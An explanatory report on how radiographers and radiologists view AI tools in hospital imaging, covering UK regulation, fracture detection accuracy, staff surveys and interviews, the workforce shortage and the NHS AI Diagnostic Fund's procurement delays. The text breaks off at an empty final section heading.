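# Radiographers' and radiologists' concerns about AI in hospital imaging: workload, cost and data storage

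## Who handles a hospital scan, and where does AI come in?

Hospital imaging departments take and interpret X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Two professions do most of this work. Radiographers, called radiologic technologists in North America, position the patient and take the image. Radiologists are doctors who interpret the image and sign the report. Over roughly the past decade, hospitals have also begun to buy AI tools, which are commercial software cleared for sale as medical devices. These tools analyse images or order the queue of scans waiting to be read.

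Staff who work with AI tools describe benefits such as shorter waits for patients and a second look at findings they might have missed. They also repeatedly raise worries about pressure to adopt the tools without a clear gain, work moving from one profession to the other, high costs, disputes over who pays, and uncertainty about where patients' images go. Most of these worries depend on who does which part of the job, so this section begins with an ordinary scan.

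### One X-ray, from request to report

When a patient comes to a British emergency department with a painful wrist after a fall, several people may share responsibility for the X-ray. UK law divides responsibility for every X-ray into four roles, which the Royal College of Radiologists lists in *IR(ME)R* (2026). The employer, in practice the hospital, writes the procedures. The referrer supplies the medical details. The practitioner justifies the exposure by weighing its benefit against the harm of the radiation. The operator carries out the practical work, which includes evaluating the image. One person can hold several of these roles at once.

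The referrer, who may be a nurse, an advanced clinical practitioner or a doctor, examines the wrist and requests the X-ray, according to NICE's 2025 assessment, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays*. NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use. The request goes into the radiology information system (RIS), which holds orders, worklists and reports.

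A radiographer then picks up the request. Somebody has to justify the exposure before it happens, and radiographers often believe they do this themselves. The Society and College of Radiographers (2018), which represents the profession in the UK, thinks many of them are mistaken and are probably authorising the X-ray under guidelines that a practitioner wrote in advance. That practitioner keeps the legal responsibility for the justification. The radiographer then confirms the patient's name, date of birth and address, asks about pregnancy where relevant, positions the wrist and makes the exposure. The images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays them, and the radiographer marks the exam as completed in the RIS.

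A clinician in the emergency department is usually the first to act on the image, and decides on treatment, sometimes with a preliminary opinion from the radiographer. The definitive report comes from a radiologist or a reporting radiographer, who is trained and authorised to report on certain images. NICE recommends that this report be ready before the patient goes home, but its clinical experts described delays of days to weeks. Fracture software is intended to help clinicians who must treat patients before the report arrives. NICE cites an estimate that clinicians miss or diagnose late around 3% to 10% of fractures on X-rays. UK law requires a recorded evaluation of every exposure, and an exposure that nobody evaluates does not count as justified. That record is usually a report in the RIS, but the Royal College of Radiologists also accepts an emergency clinician's entry in the patient's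 notes if the hospital has trained and authorised that clinician to evaluate images.

IT staff administer PACS and RIS, and an AI tool gives them more to look after. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes the intended sequence. When the radiographer enters "exam completed", the AI platform takes the images from PACS and analyses them on separately hosted servers. It returns the marked-up image to PACS and a text finding to the RIS, along with a signal that the analysis is finished. The case should move onto the reading list only after that signal. If it moves earlier, a radiologist may sign a report before the AI result arrives and then have to decide whether to reopen it.

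### Where AI enters, and who decides

AI can enter at several points along this path. HealthManagement (2026), a trade journal, lists image acquisition, triage, measurement, structured reporting and workflow management. At the scanner, software can clean up a grainy CT image so that the radiographer can use less radiation. In the reading queue, a triage tool, which sorts scans by urgency, can move a head scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top. A detection tool marks findings and can, for example, draw a box around a possible wrist fracture. Measuring tools give the diameter of a lung nodule, which the radiologist can compare with last year's scan. The newest tools use a large language model to turn findings into a draft report, which the radiologist checks before signing.

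Most of these uses are decision support, in which the tool offers a finding and a person decides. In autonomous use, software might, for example, issue a "normal" report on a chest X-ray that no person has looked at. UK law rules this out for X-rays and CT. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, states in its guidance *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* that AI may support a human evaluation but cannot replace it. The regulations cover only ionising radiation, so they do not apply to MRI or ultrasound. For image interpretation generally, the Royal College of Radiologists holds that radiologists remain legally responsible whether or not they used AI.

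Triage tools don't fit this division as well. A person still reads every scan, but nobody approves each change in the order of the queue, so a seriously ill patient waits longer if the tool misses their condition.

Decision support can also be closer to autonomy than the label suggests. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, bought and introduced BoneView, a fracture detection tool approved only for decision support. BoneView sorts each X-ray by its confidence that a fracture is present: positive above 90%, doubtful from 50% to 90%, and negative below 50%. Radiographers send most patients with a negative result straight home, and a radiologist reads all the images the next day. A person decides at every step, but it is unclear how much the software determines the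 radiographer's decision.

### What regulatory approval establishes

A CE mark allows a manufacturer to sell a device in Europe for a stated purpose. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certification body first examines the manufacturer's technical and clinical documentation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears most imaging software once the manufacturer shows that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Neither process establishes that a tool saves time, or that it will work as well on a particular hospital's scanners and patients as it did on the manufacturer's test images.

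NICE assessed five CE-marked fracture tools. Four were in class IIa, a medium-risk category, and the fifth, qMSK, was in the more demanding class IIb. Yet NICE found no study comparing clinicians' X-ray readings with and without qMSK, and restricted it to research. It allowed the NHS to use the other four for two years on condition that the companies collect more evidence.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) divides the period between approval and routine use into four stages: build a team and define the project, identify the available tools, generate evidence and evaluate the tool, then buy and deploy it. The evaluation stage often includes local validation, in which the hospital runs the tool on its own past images. Vestre Viken did this with 1,600 images at its first hospital and about 300 more at the others, because its clinicians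 did not trust the documentation that came with the CE mark. The tool passed, with accuracy close to the vendor's figures, and Severinsen and colleagues regard the exercise as the main reason staff came to trust it.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Two numbers describe how accurate such a tool is. Sensitivity is the share of real fractures it flags, and specificity is the share of fracture-free X-rays it does not flag. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a fracture.

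| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a fracture | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Tool flags nothing | 40 | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

In this example, sensitivity is 360 out of 400, or 90%, and specificity is 540 out of 600, also 90%. The 40 missed fractures are false negatives. The 60 flags on healthy bones are false positives, which make up one in seven of the 420 flags, and somebody has to look at each one and dismiss it.

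That ratio depends a lot on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool with the same two 90% rates looks for a condition present in only 10 of 1,000 scans. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, which is eleven false alarms for every real finding. Radiologists can therefore have good reason to complain about constant false alarms from software whose published accuracy looks excellent.

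Published accuracy also depends on who read the images. NICE reports that emergency physicians in a study by Duron and colleagues (2021) found 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with BoneView. The study NICE relied on for another tool, TechCare Alert, used radiologists, who had much less room to improve and went from 92% to 95%.

The software version matters too. Using figures from Bousson and colleagues (2023), NICE's analysts estimated specificity at 67% to 75% with the AI tool Rayvolve, compared with 87% for unaided reading. This made the tool look worse than no AI. The manufacturer objected that the study had tested an outdated version. Fu and colleagues (2024) found that Rayvolve raised sensitivity from 79% to 94% with little change in specificity, and NICE concluded that the tool might still be worth its cost.

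### What different studies can show

Most of these accuracy figures come from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a set of old images with and without the tool. These studies are a reasonable way to test whether the tool can help somebody see a fracture, but a poor guide to how much it would help on an ordinary shift. The readers usually see the image without the patient or the notes, and NICE's experts thought that the unaided readers had done worse than clinicians do in practice, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. None of the studies NICE reviewed took place in a UK urgent care department.

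Before-and-after studies measure an outcome such as reporting time in a real department, first without the tool and then with it. Their weakness is that other things change in the meantime. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), followed the introduction of a chest CT tool at a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia. Staffing improved and the backlog of scans eased during the rollout, so anyone who simply compared waiting times could have mistaken the effect of better staffing for an effect of the software.

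Randomised trials use chance to decide which patients or scans get AI, so a difference in results probably comes from the tool. They are the best evidence on whether a tool saves time or catches more disease. They are less useful for explaining why staff at one hospital use a tool and staff at another ignore it.

Surveys show how common an opinion is if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. That is a big assumption, because staff with strong feelings about AI are probably quicker to reply. Surveys also record what people say about their work, which can differ from what a log would show, and some respondents may never have used an AI tool.

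Interviews are useful for finding things that nobody thought to measure. One consultant in Brisbane described waiting a few hours to sign finished reports in case more AI output came through, which a study of the tool's accuracy would not have shown. But Naicker and colleagues chose interviewees for variety rather than to form a statistically representative sample, so the share who held a given view is weak evidence about radiologists in general. They also concede that interviewees may have given the answers they thought were wanted, since the whole department was adopting the tool.

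Radiographers are also scarce in this evidence. They account for 7 of the 43 interviews in Brisbane. In Norway, where radiographers became the main users of the tool, Severinsen and colleagues list only one among the nine people they interviewed just before launch, though they spoke to many more afterwards. Both studies therefore contain little evidence of what radiographers expected beforehand.

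### NASSS, a checklist for new technology

Both research teams sorted their interviews with a framework called NASSS, short for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, built it to explain why promising health technologies so often fail to last. They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six technology programmes in the UK, among them video consultations and pendant alarms. None of the six was an imaging AI tool. The framework has seven domains, which in an imaging department come down to questions like these:

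- Condition: how varied and unpredictable is the illness or injury?
- Technology: is the tool accurate and fast, and does it work with PACS and RIS?
- Value: who gains from it, and is the gain worth the price?
- Adopters: do radiographers, radiologists and patients accept it, and does it change their roles?
- Organisation: has the hospital planned the change and trained its staff?
- Wider context: what do the law, the regulators and the funding rules allow?
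- Adaptation over time: can the tool and the service adjust to each other as both change?

Researchers rate the challenges in each domain as simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into parts). In the six UK programmes, complicated projects were difficult but possible, while those that were complex in several domains rarely if ever became routine. Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that the interaction between domains decides the outcome, and that randomised trials are unlikely to reveal this interaction.

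NASSS usefully prompts interviewers to ask about more than the software, but it is much weaker as a measuring instrument. In Brisbane, the researchers counted 56 barriers and 18 enablers before the tool arrived, and 82 barriers and 33 enablers a year later. They counted coded points from interviews without weighting them by seriousness, and they treat the totals as a descriptive aid.

The domains also overlap. The Brisbane team filed changes to workflow under "organisation", while the Norwegian team put much of the same material under "condition". The Norwegian study covered broken bones in general, so the team had no single illness to discuss under "condition" and used it for findings that fitted nowhere else. Counts of barriers by domain therefore cannot be compared between hospitals.

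## What do radiographers and radiologists say worries them?

Most radiographers and radiologists who answer surveys about AI are in favour of it, and few expect it to take their jobs. They worry about losing skills, being blamed for a machine's mistake and losing track of where patients' images go. Staff who have used an AI tool also complain about its price and about software that freezes, and some radiographers feel that other people make the decisions. These answers need careful interpretation because many respondents had never used an AI tool, and several papers published in 2025 and 2026 report opinions from 2023.

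### Jobs, skills and status

The clearest reassurance about jobs comes from a UK survey, *R-AI-diographers* (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2025), which collected 322 online replies from radiographers and radiography students between June and August 2023. Of the respondents, 81.2% agreed that "AI will only ever assist radiographers, never replace them". But 80% agreed that their roles and professional identity might become quite different, and more expected job and career opportunities to shrink (31.7%) than to grow (26.9%). A radiographer can believe that the profession will survive and still expect it to have fewer posts. One respondent feared "AI efficiencies being overstated and subsequent reductions in the radiography workforce".

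Walsh and colleagues also classed 60.7% of respondents as optimistic about the longer term, but this figure deserves less weight because they counted agreement that roles may become quite different as optimism. A radiographer who expects a worse role would also agree with that statement. *R-AI-diographers* (Stogiannos, Walsh and Ohene-Botwe, 2025), the European counterpart of the UK survey, likewise describes an optimistic workforce that lacks training in AI.

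When respondents to the UK survey described their concerns in their own words, the largest group of comments (106) was about professional skills. Respondents worried that colleagues would depend on the software without knowing enough to notice its errors, or would miss an obvious abnormality because the AI had not marked it. Another 28 comments questioned whether AI would be as efficient as promised. Some radiographers also feared a loss of status, and one expected others to see them even more as "button pushers". But comments predicting a bigger or more specialised role outnumbered those predicting a loss of status by 82 to 26.

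Radiographers in the Nordic countries gave similar answers at about the same time. *A Nordic survey on artificial intelligence in the radiography profession* (Pedersen, Kusk and colleagues, 2024) reports about 421 replies per question, collected in 2023 and mostly from Denmark and Norway. While 63.9% disagreed that AI would reduce the need for radiographers, 68 of 301 people mentioned redundancy in reply to an open question about disadvantages. The UK paper appeared a year and a half after the Nordic one, but both describe opinion in 2023, so they don't show whether radiographers have since become more or less worried.

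Radiologists, like radiographers, seem to worry more about their standing than about being replaced. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), only four of 18 radiologists interviewed about their trust in AI mentioned job losses. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (2026), a review of Italian studies, cites a 2021 national survey in which 88.9% of radiologists did not fear losing their job, but 60.3% saw a risk to their reputation compared with other doctors.

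Deskilling is harder to judge, because people who use AI also describe gains in skill. *Lessons on AI implementation from senior clinical practitioners* (Stogiannos, O'Regan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from March 2023 with five senior UK staff who worked with AI. They raised deskilling as a concern but also hoped AI would free time for research and advanced practice. One, a radiotherapy physicist, expected less repetitive strain from hours of outlining organs on a screen. None of these studies measured anyone's skill before and after using a tool, so they show that the worry is common but not whether it is justified.

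### Data and blame

Data protection was the top concern in *Ethical AI*, for which Stogiannos, Georgiadou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 43 people at the European Congress of Radiology in Vienna in early 2024. The interviewees were 35 radiographers, four radiologists and four people in other jobs. They mentioned data protection and related matters, such as consent, 42 times. One pointed out that a patient with a very rare condition might recognise themselves in a supposedly anonymous image. Another said that individuals were passing large data sets to companies for money.

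One person could raise the subject several times, so the figure of 42 does not mean that 42 of the 43 people were worried. The interviewers also prompted people to talk about privacy, consent, governance and bias, which probably helped push data protection to the top. Over-reliance on AI was not among the listed prompts, so when people raised it, that was somewhat stronger evidence that staff care about it. One interviewee said that a person who sees the AI result first is more likely to follow it than someone who first looks at the image and forms an opinion to compare with the software's.

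The congress interviewees also wanted to know who is responsible when AI is wrong. Pedersen and colleagues had asked Nordic radiographers the same question, and the 426 answers showed little agreement. About 27% would hold the radiologist or reporting radiographer liable, 20% the head of the department or hospital, and 16% the company. Another 15% chose everyone on the list, and 21% did not know. Only five people chose the radiographer, although some wrote that radiographers might get the blame anyway.

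Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, found that hospitals were still negotiating who answers for AI results and who monitors the tools. Some clinicians had taken on this oversight, often as volunteers. The Royal College of Radiologists' view is that responsibility stays with the radiologist, but this is of limited help to a radiographer who has to act on an AI result before a radiologist has seen the image.

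### Price, slow purchasing and frozen screens

Staff who have used AI software can describe practical problems, such as being repeatedly logged out, as well as the general worries about liability or skills that non-users may also have. For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of the 40 staff in one Swedish department between September 2023 and May 2024. They spoke to seven radiologists, four radiographers and one physician assistant. The department used AI-Doc, software that flags suspicious findings, including blood clots in the lungs.

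The Swedish staff had trouble well before the tool was running. A radiographer said licences and hardware cost "millions", and a radiologist described a market with hundreds of products. Another radiologist said a hospital's IT department could take a year to give a final answer on a purchase, and one of the radiographers said setting up new equipment could take a further year. Once the tool was in use, it quite often froze, lagged or logged people out. One radiologist also stressed the importance of how patient data is handled when it leaves the hospital.

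The same people thought the tool improved their decisions. One radiologist said it took over work that was boring, slow and easy to get wrong, and another thought it gave newcomers more confidence. The physician assistant said it found lung clots nobody would otherwise have known about. Patients who used to go home and then get called back could now hear the result before they left, so they stayed a little longer in the department. A radiographer said the new routine brought more contact with the radiologists.

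Nilsen and colleagues warn that their volunteers may have been keener on AI than their coworkers were. This makes the volunteers' praise less reliable. But people who like a tool have little reason to exaggerate how often it freezes, so their complaints are arguably more reliable.

Cost may be a greater concern in poorer countries, though the evidence is indirect. Alhassan, Issahaku and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness and attitudes regarding artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, surveyed 296 imaging students at five Ghanaian universities in mid-2024 and found that 72.3% agreed high cost would hinder AI in Ghana. A smaller share of the Nordic radiographers, 55.4%, called AI expensive to buy, but the two questions differ, since a hospital may find a tool expensive and still buy it.

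The Ghanaian students were also less sure about their jobs than the British respondents, with 38.2% thinking AI would someday displace them as radiographers and 45.9% disagreeing. But 73.3% expected AI to improve access to care in places that have no radiologist. This benefit hardly comes up in the Swedish interviews, and it makes the cost problem more serious, because the places with most to gain may be least able to pay. However, the students were responding to ready-made statements, and most had probably never seen a hospital's budget. In Serbia, too, staff shortages were one reason radiologists welcomed AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026), although they would always put their own opinion before the AI's.

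### Where the two professions differ

In the older research, researchers spoke to 12 radiologists and 14 radiographers in five English breast screening units between 2018 and 2020, before AI had arrived in their departments, and found a sharp divide. The radiologists expected AI to take over dull tasks and leave them the interesting ones, while the radiographers were more worried about their skills and about errors. The radiologists had learned about AI at conferences and from companies. The radiographers relied more on local colleagues, and one complained that she could not get into the radiologists' websites without paying. Each profession thought the other would find AI harder to accept.

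Later studies still find this divide, but a smaller one. Radiographers now often expect AI to improve their roles, and radiologists worry about reputation, so it seems too simple to call radiologists confident and radiographers anxious. Access to knowledge has changed less. In the UK survey, 70.8% of respondents had no formal education or training in AI, although Walsh and colleagues note that the profession's regulator has since required digital skills, including AI, for registration.

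Complaints about being left out still come mainly from radiographers. One UK respondent feared that others would make decisions about AI affecting radiographers without involving them. *Radiographers' readiness for artificial intelligence (AI) leadership* (Walsh, St John-Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used 273 replies from the same 2023 survey and found that 61.9% thought radiographers were not well prepared to lead the introduction of AI. The most common reason was a lack of suitable education, followed by a lack of resources. According to the paper, professional guidance puts radiologists at the forefront of AI strategy, while radiographers have no equivalent mandate in policy.

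A radiologist in Sweden said doctors had driven the adoption of AI, and the same radiologist called the software "our tools". But a radiographer in the same department found it reassuring that doctors had been involved from the start. Radiographers may object more to learning about a new duty after someone else has agreed to it than to radiologists taking the lead.

Those new duties can include chasing an urgent report, booking another scan or, as at Vestre Viken in Norway, deciding which patients can go home. Pay barely features in the surveys, though it seems an obvious grievance when staff take on new duties. Only 28 of 383 Nordic radiographers said a higher salary would most motivate them to work with AI, while 125 chose respect and recognition from other radiographers. About half of the respondents did not use AI at work, though, so many had no extra duties to be paid for.

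Although radiologists sign the reports, it was radiographers who were uneasy about liability in the English breast units. The radiologists there felt confident that their employers would protect them if someone challenged a diagnosis made with AI. At the Vienna congress, one interviewee said that AI produced many false positives and that radiologists had to decide whether to trust the software or themselves, but a radiographer in Sweden said that their tool very rarely flagged a false finding. They were probably describing different products, so neither remark is strong evidence about AI tools in general.

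The few radiologists in these studies also disagree with the common fear about juniors. The Swedish interviewees thought the software helped inexperienced radiologists notice more by showing them subtle patterns, and the Serbian radiologists counted the training of young specialists among its benefits. They may be right, but a trainee who always sees the software's mark first gets less practice at finding the abnormality alone, and interviews cannot show which effect is larger.

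### What changed once staff used a tool

The best evidence on changing attitudes comes from an NHS trust that introduced a chest X-ray tool to flag possible lung cancer. Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024) surveyed its imaging staff before the tool arrived, then one and seven months afterwards. According to Health Imaging's *AI implementation improves when radiology staff concerns are considered*, radiographers now had to request a second reading, due within 30 minutes, when the tool flagged an X-ray. If the reader agreed with the AI, the radiographers contacted the CT department and tried to arrange a same-day scan.

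Before the launch, staff wrote about what might happen to their roles. A month after it, they were mostly frustrated with getting the technology to work. By seven months, their hopes of saving the department time had faded, and they saw faster follow-up for patients as the main benefit. They also described smaller logistical problems.

The trust later withdrew the tool. Two months afterwards, Packer, Dean and colleagues asked staff some of the questions again for *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (2026).

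| | Before launch | One month | Seven months | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 45 | 29 | 53 | 40 |
| Saw a benefit for patients | 71% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Saw a logistical burden | no figure | 52% | 26% | 35% |

About as many staff believed the tool benefited patients after losing it as before they had seen it work. Their views on how much trouble it caused did change. The fall from 52% to 26% is larger than chance would usually produce with this many replies, although different people may have answered each time.

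Staff may also have grown more willing to have AI used on their own scans. Before the launch, 31% would have accepted this, compared with 47% at seven months, but with so few replies, that difference could easily be chance. In every round, most respondents opposed letting the AI work autonomously.

After the tool was withdrawn, some staff were relieved to lose the extra work and others regretted losing a faster pathway. Staff also mentioned the emotional strain of dealing with patients sent for urgent checks because of the AI result, which a measure of reading time would not include. Only five of the 40 replies came from staff who report on images. Two of them were disappointed, and one admitted to having come to rely on the tool. Only one person said this, but such reliance is hard to notice while the software is still running.

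Staff at the Royal Surrey hospital were more enthusiastic. Phillips reports in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, an article in the Society of Radiographers' magazine, that radiographers and members of the AI team called the results of their chest X-ray tool "phenomenal" and credited it with cutting waits. People who deployed a tool are likely to speak well of it, so their praise shows that a rollout can please the staff closest to it, but not how the whole department felt.

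Experience with AI seems to moderate radiologists' views. The Italian review describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, in which 85% of those who did not use AI saw potential benefits. Among users, 30% found it decisive and 27% found it ineffective. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI*, from 2022, covered 276 radiologists who had used AI. About three quarters of those who used it for diagnosis considered it generally reliable, but 69.8% saw no significant reduction in their workload, which is the gain hospitals most often hope for.

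Trust also depends on local evidence. In Sweden, one radiologist came to trust the software by reading scans alongside it and seeing that the answers matched. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), radiologists' confidence was highest, at 9.3 out of 10, for AI tested on local data.

### Who answered, and what had they used?

The studies differ a great deal in how much their respondents knew about AI at first hand.

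| Who answered | When | Experience of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 43 people at a European congress (Stogiannos and colleagues) | Early 2024 | 72% had used AI tools |
| 322 UK radiographers and students (Walsh and colleagues) | Mid-2023 | 57% had never used AI, as far as they knew |
| About 421 Nordic radiographers (Pedersen and colleagues) | 2023 | 51% did not use AI in clinical practice |
| 232 radiologists in Lombardy (*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*) | 2024 | 36% used it daily, 25% were unsure |
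| 12 staff in one Swedish department (Nilsen and colleagues) | 2023–24 | All worked with the tool or the routines around it |

A quarter of the Lombardy radiologists did not know whether they used AI. A likely explanation is that some AI now comes built into scanners and viewing software. If so, some of the radiographers who answered "never used" may also have used it without knowing.

Self-selection is a problem in nearly all of these samples. The researchers distributed the UK survey through their own contacts, social media and a conference. The Nordic survey reached an estimated 4.9% of the region's radiographers through social media, and many of the 586 people who started it did not finish. Even the chest X-ray surveys, which went to everyone in the department, got replies from at most about a quarter of staff. A figure such as 81.2% is therefore good evidence that many radiographers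 do not expect AI to replace them, but it is not a reliable estimate of the exact share.

A survey from Saudi Arabia shows that a high percentage can be misleading. For *Perceptions of artificial intelligence for radiographic image accuracy*, Kaifi, Yamani and colleagues (2026) received 81 replies in 2025, 68 of them from students and only nine from working radiographers. Although 91.4% of respondents rated their knowledge of AI as good or excellent, 60.5% had never used it in radiology. Those who agreed with favourable statements about AI also tended to agree more that it would replace radiographers. The researchers think some respondents may simply have tended to agree with any statement in the questionnaire.

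Newer surveys by the professional bodies fill only part of the gap. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Colarieti, 2024) reports an early 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members. The responses associated AI with greater efficiency, but they mixed what members had experienced with what they expected. The Royal College of Radiologists commissioned a UK-wide poll on AI, described in Clinical Services Journal's *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS*, but the poll covered the public rather than the people who read the scans.

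## Why do hospitals adopt AI before its gains are clear?

English hospitals have adopted AI early mainly because they have more scans than their radiologists can read and central government has helped to pay for the software. Neither is evidence that the software will help. A national programme offered chest imaging AI to about half of England's acute hospital trusts, and its evaluators found long delays and inconsistent effects. A large randomised trial then found that using AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue did not lead to earlier lung cancer diagnoses. Eleven weeks after that result, the government announced that every trust in England would get chest X-ray AI.

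### Too few radiologists for the scans

In 2025 the UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed, a gap equivalent to more than 2,300 full-time doctors. These figures come from *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, HealthManagement's summary of the Royal College of Radiologists' latest annual census. The shortfall a year earlier was 29%, according to Healthcare Management's *Challenges facing radiology and clinical oncology laid bare*.

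| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of consultant radiologists | 29% | 32% |
| Forecast shortfall without action | 39% by 2029 | 40% by 2030 |
| Departments with a freeze on hiring radiologists | 19% | 36% |
| NHS spending on private companies that read scans remotely | £216 million | £241 million |

The hiring figures come from AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*, and the spending figures come from its *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. Short-term measures to cover the radiologist shortage cost the NHS a total of £362 million in 2025, and nearly one million scan results in England still took more than a month.

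Demand is also growing faster than the workforce. In 2024 the number of radiologists rose by 4.7% while demand for CT and MRI rose by 8%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. Some of the extra demand comes from government policy. In Clinical Services Journal's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner*, Stephen Harden, the College's president, welcomed wider lung cancer screening but warned that it could add to delays without more doctors to read the scans.

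The hiring freezes suggest that the shortage is due to a lack of money as well as a lack of candidates. A department that cannot hire a radiologist may still be able to accept software that somebody else pays for, even if it would prefer the radiologist. The largest shortfalls are in small acute hospitals, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026). These hospitals probably also have the fewest IT staff and managers to spare for installing AI.

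### What policy documents promise and what staff report

Policy documents present AI mainly as a way to make diagnosis faster. In *AI Diagnostic Fund*, NHS England justified its chest imaging programme by citing the more than 600,000 chest X-rays taken in England each month and the hope of finding lung cancer earlier. Hospitals are also under pressure to give patients a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious chest X-ray, a target they find very hard to meet, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Hospitals that keep missing it have a reason to try anything that promises to save time.

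Hospital staff describe some of the same pressures in more local terms. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who were buying and installing the tools. Trusts with long waiting lists wanted software that would move urgent scans forward, while trusts that had recorded many safety incidents with misplaced feeding tubes wanted software that checks the tube's position. These trusts had a particular problem in mind, even though the money came from a national programme.

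Ramsay and colleagues do not list fear of falling behind other hospitals among the main drivers of adoption, although people may be reluctant to give it as a reason. Competitive motives are easier to find at national level. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) includes an ambition to make the NHS a world leader in adopting AI, a goal that is as much about industry and national standing as about patients.

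Vendors also have an interest in making AI look like something most hospitals already have. Mark Phillips wrote *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* for the imaging AI company Harrison.ai, where he is chief clinical officer. His subtitle mentions more than 58 NHS trusts and health boards, and he begins with a patient whose early lung cancer was found after AI highlighted a faint shadow. Her story shows that the software can help a patient, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it also needs to know how many healthy people the software flags.

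### How the AI Diagnostic Fund chose its tools

NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund in 2023 with £21 million for 66 hospital trusts, an average of about £320,000 each. The trusts belonged to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups that coordinate scanning and reporting. Each network chose one tool for all its participating trusts.

In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed this process in ten of the networks by interviewing staff and suppliers, sitting in on meetings and reading the scoring documents. Suppliers first had to join a national list by showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. They then chose which networks to bid to, and each network received four to nine bids.

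In each network, a panel that included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists scored the bids separately before agreeing on a winner. Depending on the network, quality counted for 40% to 80% of the total score and price for 20% to 50%. The winners ranked between first and third on quality but as low as seventh on price, so most networks did not simply buy the cheapest tool.

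However, the panels judged quality mostly from documents, though some also watched suppliers give presentations. Several members found the documents too long or too technical, and some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had rarely adapted their plans to the local computer systems, even when the network had described those systems in its specification. Panel members suggested that seeing the software run on their own systems would have helped. Every panel also had to consider equality, but some interviewees called this "box-ticking" and it seldom changed the outcome.

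Sixteen suppliers bid, but only two won contracts. One supplied six of the ten networks and the other supplied three, while the last network was still choosing. Nine networks wanted AI for chest X-rays and one wanted it for CT. Eight wanted it to prioritise scans.

The choice of supplier may matter a lot. Maiter and colleagues (2026) compared commercial tools for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays and found that different tools often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did but raised many more false alarms, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*. The networks had to choose before this comparison was available.

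### Why the contracts were late

NHS England announced the Fund in June 2023 and expected signed contracts by November and clinical use by December. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, the trusts signed in March, May and September 2024, which was four, six and ten months late.

Suppliers that were not selected caused part of the delay. They sent every network queries, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with this and thought AI was more commercial than the areas they were used to. Some trusts also had existing relationships with particular suppliers, and their clinicians preferred to stay with them.

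The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, a lead trust signed and the others agreed to adopt its contract, while in others every trust did its own paperwork. These arrangements added several weeks, so they explain only part of the ten-month delay. The timetable was probably unrealistic from the start, because it gave busy departments about six months from the announcement, including part of a winter, to start treating patients with a new kind of software.

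After signing a contract, trusts still had work to do before they could use a tool. They had different versions of PACS and RIS, so engineers often had to connect the same software again at each trust. Each trust also had its own safety and data protection forms, and many would not accept forms written elsewhere. Some approval committees met so rarely that they delayed projects. One trust avoided this delay by inviting its clinical safety officer to a project meeting to review the risks immediately.

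Interviewees said that dedicated project managers made a clear difference. Where there were none, clinical and IT staff did the job on top of their usual work, so a programme meant to relieve overstretched departments initially took up more of their time.

By November 2024, a year after the contracts were due, 24 of the 66 trusts were using AI in clinical practice. By June 2025, the number had risen to 43. *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Nuffield Trust, 2024) suggested considering national procurement so that networks could concentrate on installation. That would avoid repeating the same competition a dozen times, but trusts would still have different IT systems, and one poor choice would affect the whole country.

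### What happened once the tools were running

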